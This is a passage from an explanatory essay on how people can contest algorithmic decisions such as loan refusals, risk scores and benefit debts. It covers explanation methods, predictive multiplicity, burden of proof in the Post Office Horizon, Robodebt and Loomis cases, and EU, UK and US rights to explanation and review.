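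The chemistry reader can use the same distinction. If a second language model gives a pH of 7, she has a reason to check the first model's answer of 5.1, but not yet to replace it. A reliable reference table could show her whether either answer is right.

### Three senses of a correct decision

To say what a given piece of evidence shows, Freiesleben and colleagues first define what it means for a decision to be correct. Their definitions use the following symbols:

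- y is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if she will not.
- x stands for her true features, and x̃ for the features in the bank's record.
- p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x will repay, and p̂ is the model's estimate of it.
- τ is the threshold that this probability must exceed for the bank to lend.

A decision of 1 means that the bank lends, and 0 means that it refuses.

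| Decision | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d∗ = y | Whether she will in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | The true probability, given her true features |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | The model's estimate, given the recorded features |

The bank in the earlier example refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.6, which means a probability of repayment below 0.4. The applicant's estimated probability of repayment is 0.2. If this is also the true probability for people like her, the refusal is epistemically correct, although it is normatively incorrect for the two in ten who would repay. If the true probability is 0.5, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, even for those who would default. If it is 0.3, the model's estimate is wrong but the refusal is still epistemically correct,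 because 0.3 is also below the threshold.

A decision is "normatively correct" here if it achieves the decision-maker's own aim, such as lending only to people who will repay or failing only students who cheated, whether or not it is morally right. A student accused of cheating has a better chance of proving a decision normatively incorrect than a rejected loan applicant does, because the student has either cheated or not by the time the school decides, while nobody can observe future repayment when deciding on a loan.

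From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what she will do or has done | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her true features | False entries in the record, conflict between equally good models |
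| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for some possible person with similar features | A clash between an intuition and a counterfactual or an Anchor |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for her or for some possible person with similar features | A clash between an intuition and LIME |

"Similar" means within a chosen distance ε of her recorded features. If her record is accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, because she is then one of the people with similar features. Somewhere contestability implies somewhere inaccuracy, because the model can get a decision wrong only if its probability is on the wrong side of the threshold.

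The top two levels have no such logical connection. A loan refusal can be right given everything in the record, even if the applicant would have repaid. It can also rest on a bad estimate and happen to turn down someone who would have defaulted. Freiesleben and colleagues rank normative contestability higher because it gives a stronger reason to overturn the decision.

### What an explanation can reveal about errors

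Many writers hope that explanations will help people find mistakes. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argued that explanations could do this when combined with human intuition. For example, an applicant might learn how the model treats some feature and realise that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test the idea on three kinds of explanation, each paired with an intuition it might contradict.

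A counterfactual explanation describes a record that is as similar as possible to the applicant's but gets the opposite decision. Such an explanation may clash with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found this in a model they trained on a German data set of 1,000 borrowers. The model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 38 more.

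LIME runs the lender's model on many slightly altered versions of a single applicant's record and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show roughly how the output changes near that record. These weights may conflict with an intuition about the direction of a feature's effect, such as that a larger loan should never improve someone's chances. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight.

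An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for similar records. In another German example, the model refused anyone with a low value for current account status and a loan term above 31.5 months. This may clash with someone's intuition about sufficient reasons, such as the view that large savings should be enough for a loan even if the term is long.

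These examples show what a clash looks like, but not how common clashes are. Freiesleben and colleagues looked at every refused applicant and chose the one with the closest counterfactual. They also used a poor model, a decision tree that they deliberately allowed to overfit its training data. It was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

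Suppose the loan applications for 1,344 and 1,382 deserve the same decision. The model refuses the smaller loan and accepts the larger one, so it must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be accepting the larger loan, in which case the applicant should get neither.

A simplified example, adapted from one of their counterexamples, makes this easy to check. Suppose a single feature x between 0 and 1 measures creditworthiness, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The bank's threshold for lending is a repayment probability of 0.5. The bank's model mistakenly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

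| Feature x | True probability | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Lend | 0.80 | Lend |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She is right to think that such a small difference should not matter, but refusing her was correct, and the model's mistake is approving a record at 0.26. At 0.60, LIME would show that greater creditworthiness lowers the model's estimate, which is absurd. But all the model's decisions between 0.50 and 0.70 are correct, because its estimates and the true probabilities in that range are all above the threshold.

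Intuitions can also be false. A lender may treat two otherwise identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other 18, because only the older one can legally sign the contract. Very high earners with irregular income may be riskier than people who earn a little less.

Clashes are still useful to an applicant. In the German case, the lender cannot defend both the refusal at 1,344 and the approval at 1,382. It should either approve the smaller loan too or admit that its model would have approved a bad loan to nearly the same applicant. This seems a good reason for a review, though not for a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such clashes very weak evidence, because nearly every model is wrong somewhere. The evidence is surely stronger if the two records are almost identical than if the neighbourhood includes people who have little in common with the applicant.

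Anchors are a partial exception that the paper overlooks. If a rule about sufficient reasons is true and covers the applicant herself, then she should have got the loan, and the refusal is wrong in her own case as well as somewhere nearby. In the paper's counterexample, the rule does not cover the person whose decision is at issue. The exception rarely helps in practice, because rules without exceptions are hard to find, and even someone with a very high salary may have too much debt. The applicant also would not need the Anchor, since she already knew that the bank had refused her and the rule would be enough to show that the refusal was wrong.

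### When one counterfactual is enough

Counterfactuals are better evidence of discrimination than of a mistaken prediction. If an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else in her record unchanged, she can object that the employer's system used her race as a reason to reject her. She does not have to show that she would have done the job well. Huang and Grote think this can be enough grounds for a challenge, although the law on such comparisons is complicated.

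An applicant may never see the counterfactual that would support a challenge, because any decision has many counterfactuals. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a man called Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, however the program measures the size of a change.

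A test may also need to change several forbidden features at once. A system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With one alternative value for each feature, three forbidden features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An employer who is allowed to choose which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones, a practice known as explanation hacking.

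A counterfactual about a permitted feature needs more support. Even if Kyle Behm had learned that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the job. Reports from his previous employers indicated that the disorder had not affected his work, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

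### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with almost the same accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same person. Developers have to choose a type of model, its settings, the features, and a random starting point for training, and different choices can produce models that make their mistakes about different people. Researchers call the set of these similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

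Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models, and 7 of them would grant an applicant's loan while 13 would refuse it. If she should get the loan, 13 of the 20 models are wrong about her. If she should not, 7 are wrong. So at least 7 of the 20 are wrong in either case, which gives an estimated lower bound on error of

min(7, 13) ÷ 20 = 0.35.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and call the result an individual's conflict ratio. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

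Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the bound holds for a model drawn at random from the process that produced the set, provided the applicant's record is accurate. The bank uses one particular model, which is among the 13 that refuse her, so the bound does not show that its refusal has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the bank's model is right about her, and the mistaken models are ones the bank doesn't use. The chance that the bank is wrong is the chance that she should have got the loan, and the split between the models does not determine it. Freiesleben and colleagues also allow the bank to reply that it has good reason to think its model is better than the others.

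The bound is also the same whichever side the majority is on. If 13 of the 20 models would grant the loan, the figure is still 0.35, although the applicant has a much better argument than if only 7 would grant it. And 20 models are a small sample. If 7 of the 20 would grant the loan, the share among all the models the bank might have trained could plausibly be between 18 and 57 per cent.

For these reasons, a split between models is better evidence for a review than for a reversal, although Freiesleben and colleagues list it among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal. A split shows that the bank's choice of model may have decided the case. A reviewer should look for other evidence about the applicant, since more models trained on the same data may not settle it. Agreement between models does not prove that a decision is right either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid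 Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity measures consistency between models, not correctness. All 20 models could refuse Aisha because all 20 use the same false figure for her debts.

The result also depends on which models the bank counts as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which no model could predict half the cases better than a coin toss. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, the models behaved alike even in these cases, which hid much of the conflict. Training only 200 models on random resamples of the data revealed most of it. A bank that wanted to look consistent could therefore train its models on the same sample and vary only the random starting point.

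An applicant could exaggerate the conflict by including worse models. Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. In a test with American census data, the best model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, so one that was right 67.6 per cent of the time would have qualified. A bank could fairly deny that these two are equally good. Both sides need to agree on how large a gap in accuracy to allow before they know how it affects the case.

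Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports reporting conflict ratios, though the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act requires documentation of a high-risk system's accuracy for specific persons, and they think models that split evenly on a person's case cannot predict it reliably. However, the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer might answer that group figures are sufficient. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to check every affected person goes beyond what the Act currently requires of the organisations that use these systems.

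### Prison risk scores in Catalonia

Predictive multiplicity affects more people in some systems than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison after release. The scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo used the records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy.

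Two of these models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for a random inmate 91 per cent of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of inmates, even though they weighted the same features very differently. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo had also required the models to make similar errors across demographic groups and never to penalise progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a problem for some inmates, but it does not make every score arbitrary.

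Singh and Castillo propose to give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. They call this a "built-in appeal", because inmates benefit from disagreement between the models without having to discover it. The proposal applies the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Under this rule, disagreement is enough to overturn an unfavourable prediction, but only because the institution has decided who should get the benefit of the doubt.

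Singh and Castillo tested this rule against single scoring models from an earlier stage of their work, using data on the 1,881 people released in 2019. The rule wrongly labelled 27.8 per cent of the people who did not return to prison as likely to return, compared with 43.0 per cent for the single models. It missed 31.1 per cent of those who did return, compared with 17.0 per cent for the single models. In all, the rule wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as likely to return, but missed nearly 80 more who did.

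Part of the gain comes from the training data. For recent years, Singh and Castillo could include people who had already returned to prison, but not those who might still return within the five-year limit. The data therefore contained too many people who returned, and a lenient rule partly corrected for this. Singh and Castillo expect any such system to have the same problem, since nobody can confirm that a person has stayed out of prison for five years until that time has passed. A bank could not simply copy the rule, because lending to everyone whom one model in 78 would accept might lose it a lot of money, and the borrowers who defaulted would suffer too.

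In Catalonia, staff and judges also use information other than the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models affects the people who make the final decisions.

### False records

A false entry in the record can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the bank's record shows that Aisha's debt payments take up 50 per cent of her income, but the true figure is 30. She proves this with her bank statements, and the model approves her when someone enters the correct figure. If the model is right about the corrected record, the refusal was epistemically incorrect.

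The bank could avoid this conclusion only by denying that its model gives the right decision for Aisha's true features, which would be awkward because it relies on the model for everyone else. Freiesleben and colleagues assume in their theorem that the model gives the correct decision for every record, but their proof needs this only for the corrected record. Aisha can therefore use the model against the bank without having to defend the whole model.

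Not every false entry justifies a reversal. If the model would still refuse Aisha with the correct entry, the bank should fix its record, but she has not shown that its decision was mistaken. Some entries are uncertain rather than false. A self-employed applicant may have no typical month from which to calculate her income, and the decision may depend on which months the bank averages.

Many errors are invisible to the person concerned. A credit history may list the same debt twice, or include a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. The applicant knows what she wrote on the form, but not what the bank found elsewhere. This is another reason for the bank to show her the full record.

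### Facts the model never considered

Sometimes the record is accurate but leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call a missing fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the correct decision. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The vegan patient with thalassaemia also has overruling evidence if the hospital's model did not account for the disease.

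Suppose people with the loan applicant's record repay with probability 0.2, but those whose defaults came from a short illness repay with probability 0.7. The bank lends when the probability of repayment is above 0.4. Its refusal is correct given the record alone, but incorrect once it knows that a short illness caused the applicant's defaults. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know.

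The paper also offers a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this holds only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 0.35 probability of repaying, and the bank lends only above 0.4. It refuses all of them, including the 70 who would be expected to repay. New evidence then divides them into 100 people with a probability of 0.45 and 100 with a probability of 0.25. The bank now lends to the first group, of whom 55 are expected to default, and refuses the second, of whom 25 would be expected to repay. The expected number of mistakes therefore rises from 70 to 80.

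The bank is still better off with the new fact. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense if wrongly refusing someone costs 1.5 times as much as lending to someone who defaults. If each default costs one unit, the mistakes cost 70 × 1.5 = 105 before the new fact and 55 + 25 × 1.5 = 92.5 after it. Considering more evidence is therefore still justified, provided that mistakes are judged by their total cost rather than their number.

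The bank probably has no figures for borrowers who defaulted during a short illness, so the applicant has to persuade an official that the illness makes enough of a difference, and the official has to estimate how much. Applicants will also tend to mention only the facts that help them, so a reviewer should ask for documents and consider what else might be relevant, such as whether the illness is likely to return.

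Some mistakes can't be shown to be mistakes at the time of the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant with hopeless finances who is refused a loan but later wins the lottery. The refusal was normatively incorrect, because the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Letting people question the model

An applicant can look for these grounds more easily if she can experiment with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative records and see the model's output for each. Aisha could enter her true debt figure and find out whether the error affected the output. Huang and Grote similarly want people to choose their own counterfactuals. Behm could have asked about his test score and his race, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a doctorate.

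Access of this kind has several costs:

- **Disclosure of the model.** Someone who can see the scores could reconstruct a simple credit formula with three features from four queries, by changing one feature at a time. A large network would take many more, but repeated queries might also reveal private information about people in the training data.
- **Gaming.** Applicants might learn to change whatever the model rewards without becoming any likelier to repay. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are usually better placed to do this, so access could increase inequality.
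- **Expense.** Banks would have to run the service, check the documents people submit and, if they report predictive multiplicity, train additional models.
- **Expertise.** People may not know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder, but he might not have realised that it was relevant to the test.

Limiting the number of queries reduces the risk of disclosure, but it also makes a badly chosen query a bigger setback. Huang and Grote suggest that people could test their most plausible suspicions first, or spread their queries over different kinds of features. They also propose case workers who know the model and the law, and who could ask useful questions, as a doctor asks a patient with unexplained headaches about her habits. This would help people most but also cost the most. To protect trade secrets, Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting a trusted third party inspect the model on the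 applicant's behalf.

The objections are weakest against showing people their own records, which reveals little about the model and requires no statistics. They are stronger against allowing unlimited queries. A reasonable arrangement might give everyone their own record and a few queries, with expert help and further access when a decision has serious consequences. Freiesleben and colleagues add that if an institution cannot afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision. People without such support seem to do badly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts one favourable outcome in 11 cases where the challenger had no access to the evidence.

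### Challenging the norms themselves

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold decision-makers to their own norms. This is a practical strength because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has a reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will. But this approach doesn't help an applicant who objects to what the bank wants. Similarly, if a school fails every student who used AI in an exam, a student who used it has to argue that the school should permit it, because she cannot win by showing that the detector made a mistake.

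The threshold raises the same problem. An applicant with a 0.35 probability of repaying may think the bank should lend above 0.3. The bank's refusal is epistemically correct by its own definition, which includes the threshold she disputes. The data can also reflect an injustice. If employers have underpaid a group, its members may in fact be less likely to repay, and the model can predict this accurately while making their position worse.

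People can challenge these norms by appealing to a standard outside the institution, such as anti-discrimination law or reasons that all citizens could accept. Computer scientists have tried to formalise arguments about norms, but Freiesleben and colleagues object that one such system needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments' strength.

As a political alternative, Alfrink and colleagues want developers to let affected people dispute a system's purpose, data and values before it makes any decisions. These people might serve on something like a jury, or elect representatives to a board. The process should be adversarial and continue after launch, because a single consultation can easily end up being just for show, and developers usually have more power than the people they consult.

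The broad definition of contestability has an advantage here. If the bank lowers its threshold for one applicant because she argues well, it treats her differently from everyone else with the same score. A successful objection to the threshold should change the outcome for all of them. Alfrink and colleagues therefore recommend that people be able to bring group challenges, and that institutions publish individual appeals so that others can recognise their own cases.

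## Who has to prove that an output is right or wrong

Aisha can prove that the bank's debt figure is wrong because she has her own bank statements. Many people who dispute an output have no such evidence, and the organisation relying on the output may have none to show that it is right. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Lawyers distinguish two kinds. Someone with the *legal* burden loses if the evidence as a whole falls short of the required standard. Someone with only an *evidential* burden has to produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute, and then the other side must disprove it. A legal presumption that a computer works properly normally imposes only an evidential burden, but a person who cannot see the computer's records can be unable to meet even that.

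### Default and challenge

Some philosophers think that justification itself works like this. In "A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification" (1978), David Annis proposed that a person is justified in a belief if she can meet the objections that an appropriate group of people raise because they really doubt it. A layman who says that a virus causes polio can defend himself by mentioning a newspaper report. A medical student who says the same in an exam needs a stronger defense, because his examiners are entitled to ask harder questions.

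Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), described assertion as having a "default and challenge" structure. Someone who makes a claim allows others to repeat it on her authority, and takes on a duty to defend it if somebody challenges it with good reason. Michael Williams, in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), contrasted this with the view that nobody is entitled to a claim before giving evidence for it. That view leads to a regress, because the evidence consists of further claims that need their own evidence. The regress need not start on the default-and-challenge view, because a challenger also needs a reason. For example, someone who is told "You might be dreaming", without any reason to think so, does not have to prove that she is awake.

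People's claims usually deserve to be accepted unless there is reason to doubt them, because most of what people say about everyday matters is true, they can lose their reputation if it isn't, and those around them often know enough to object. To earn the same default, an AI output needs at least a good test record, which can take the place of the first reason, or an organisation that answers for the output, which can take the place of the second.

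A default is better supported if informed people have had the chance to object and found nothing wrong, but this third reason for relying on it is often missing. When a bank uses a model to decide on a loan, the applicant doesn't know how the model works, and its developers don't know her circumstances. The bank could combine what they know, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that decision-makers have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions. If nobody who could object can see the relevant facts, a lack of objections is almost no evidence that an output is right.

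### The English presumption and the Post Office

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English criminal courts once excluded a computer's records unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had operated properly, or that any fault could not have affected the records. The proof did not have to come from a computer expert. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew how the shop's tills normally worked.

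The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It thought the requirement served no useful purpose, partly because it believed most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrongly entered data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not.

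The Post Office was by then introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. One defendant, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about faults in Horizon, largely without success.

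In 2019, the High Court found in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It criticised the Post Office for treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a certain loss, and for proceeding as if the accused had to prove that no money was missing.

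The legal burden stayed with the prosecution, which had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption required defendants only to produce some evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in error logs and transaction data that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A sub-postmaster could deny taking anything, but a jury could discount her denial because a thief would also deny it.

The presumption also rests on the wrong reference class. Suppose that in one month a software fault creates a false shortfall in 10 branches out of 10,000, and theft creates a real one in another 10. The accounts are right for 99.9 per cent of branches, so it is sensible to presume that they are right for a branch chosen at random. But the system's overall record is nearly irrelevant to prosecutors, because they see only the 20 branches with shortfalls, and half of those shortfalls are false.

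Reform has so far addressed the Horizon convictions but has not abolished the presumption behind them. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on how courts should treat software-generated evidence, excluding routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

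Even if section 69 had been brought back, it might not have protected the sub-postmasters, because a witness who knew Horizon only from ordinary use could have vouched for it. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a two-stage procedure instead. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known errors, its audits and how it manages software changes. If this material gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable enough for the point at issue. Reliability would still be presumed in ordinary cases, but the other side would have the information it needs to challenge it.

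### Robodebt

Vredenburgh gives the example of a seasonal worker whose yearly income the Australian government spread evenly over every fortnight. The example comes from a real scheme, which became known as Robodebt. The welfare department compared the annual income that the tax office had on record with what people had reported while claiming benefits. Its staff had long treated mismatches as leads and then looked for evidence, for instance by asking employers. From 2016 the department instead wrote to recipients asking them to confirm or correct the figures online. If people didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the system used the averages and could demand repayment.

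The mismatch between averaged and reported income was a good reason to ask questions, but it was poor evidence of a debt, since many people claim benefits precisely because their income is irregular. Robodebt treated the mismatch as proof of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. In the terms Huang and Grote use for challenges, it went straight from the triggering standard to the overturn standard. Recipients might need payslips from several years earlier, from employers that had since closed, while the department had legal powers to obtain information and recipients did not.

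In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about $2,754 in the Federal Court. The department had already reduced it to $1.48 after looking at her actual earnings. The government conceded the case, and the court declared that the income averages could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the original amount. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis. Australian law had required the government to have evidence of a debt all along. Recipients carried the burden of proof only because the letters and the website put it on them, and most had no way of knowing that this was contrary to the law.

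Horizon's figures came from a program with hidden bugs, whereas Robodebt's arithmetic was correct and simple enough to do by hand. A rule requiring the government to prove that its computer worked properly would not have helped in Robodebt, because the computer did work properly. The government also needed to prove that the output supported its conclusion.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

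In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered who has to show that a risk score is sound when its formula is secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high on all its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's developer treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret.

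The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and his own answers to the questionnaire, and that the score had not determined the outcome. But accurate inputs do not show that the program weights them correctly, and Loomis could not test the weights, just as sub-postmasters could not read Fujitsu's error logs. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court held that he had not met his burden of showing that the judge had relied on sex as a factor. The judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which Loomis also had no way to test.

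For future cases, the court required a written warning to accompany COMPAS scores. The warning must state that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores compare offenders with groups, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. These limits reduce the influence of an untested score, but they do not require anyone to test it. Wisconsin could have required prosecutors to produce a local validation study without making the company disclose its weights.

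### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires a party calling an expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by presenting a program's output without an expert. Rule 901 would then require only enough evidence that a jury could find the process accurate, which is a much lower standard.

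Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, the evidence would have to pass the Rule 702 test if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The party using the output would have to show that its methods are reliable, with no presumption in the machine's favour. Some critics fear that the rule will encourage parties to leave out the expert, who is the only person the other side can question.

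The federal judiciary's rule-making committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court have to approve a new rule, and Congress then has time to block it, so on the usual timetable the earliest it could take effect is December 2027. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because his was a state case and the federal rules of evidence do not apply to sentencing.

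### Rights to information and review

Trials have a judge who can exclude evidence, but most people who lose a loan or a benefit never see one. Schmude and colleagues note that courts could not cope if everyone contested automated decisions in front of them. Legislators have therefore given people rights against the organisation itself. These rights differ in how a person comes to have them and what she gets:

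| Right | Who can use it, and what triggers it | What she can demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects; she has to ask | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides how and why to use her data |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Anyone subject to such a decision under a contract or by consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a chance to contest | The controller |
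| AI Act Article 86 | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, if she considers the effect harmful | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any credit applicant the lender turns down | The specific main reasons | The creditor |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone refused credit, insurance or work because of a consumer report | Notice of the report's source, a free copy, and an investigation of disputed entries | The user of the report, then the reporting agency |

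These oblige the organisation to supply information or take another look, which makes it easier to raise a doubt, but none of them gives her a favourable decision simply because she objects.

### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, object that the right to an explanation is also limited to solely automated decisions. It would cover a robot judge, but courts use systems that assist human judges, for example by predicting reoffending or drafting judgments. A bank could similarly try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm" on every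 refusal.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for a company that supplies a score to argue that only its customer makes the decision. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores, how it had calculated hers. The agency gave her only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it had supplied a score but the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation from either company, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

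The ruling helps an applicant only if someone establishes that the lender relied heavily on the score. The lender has the statistics on how often its staff depart from scores, so it should produce them. A lender that claims its officers use their own judgment could show that they approve a fair number of low-scoring applicants.

The GDPR sometimes shifts the burden more directly. Article 5 requires the controller, here the bank, to keep personal data accurate and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Aisha can get a copy of her data under Article 15 and demand a correction under Article 16. Under Article 18, she can also restrict the bank's use of the disputed debt figure while the bank checks it, so she does not have to prove the figure wrong before the bank stops using it. This supports Freiesleben and colleagues' claim that people already have legal rights to some of the evidence they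 need. The claim is most convincing for false records, and it is less clear that anyone can make a bank train 20 further models to find out whether their results for the same person would differ.

### Trade secrets and the actual procedure

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court interpreted the phrase "meaningful information". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the check, would not explain it properly, citing trade secrecy. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the court recognised a genuine right to an explanation and said the main purpose of that right is to enable people to contest decisions.

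The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that produced the customer's "actual" result, a word quoted in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC. A general description of credit scoring is not enough, and neither is a complex formula, because the customer could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, though such a counterfactual is only weak evidence that the refusal was wrong.

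The court's treatment of trade secrets is more useful. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access to all trade secrets in advance. Loomis lost without any judge having seen the weights. Under the European rule, the company could still keep them from him, but it would have to give them to the authority or a court.

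### Changes to Article 22

The EU has not yet amended Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators were still negotiating them after the separate AI rules passed in July 2026. The Commission's draft would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let them rely on a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The safeguards would remain, but organisations would find it easier to justify automating decisions.

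In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which the government brought into force in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, on any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data. The older restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations that automate decisions must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These duties apply when a decision has no "meaningful" human involvement, so having someone click "confirm" without thinking does not remove them.

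The old article required the organisation to have a special justification before automating a decision. The new one mostly leaves it to the person affected to object afterwards, though she should now at least know that there is a decision to object to.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

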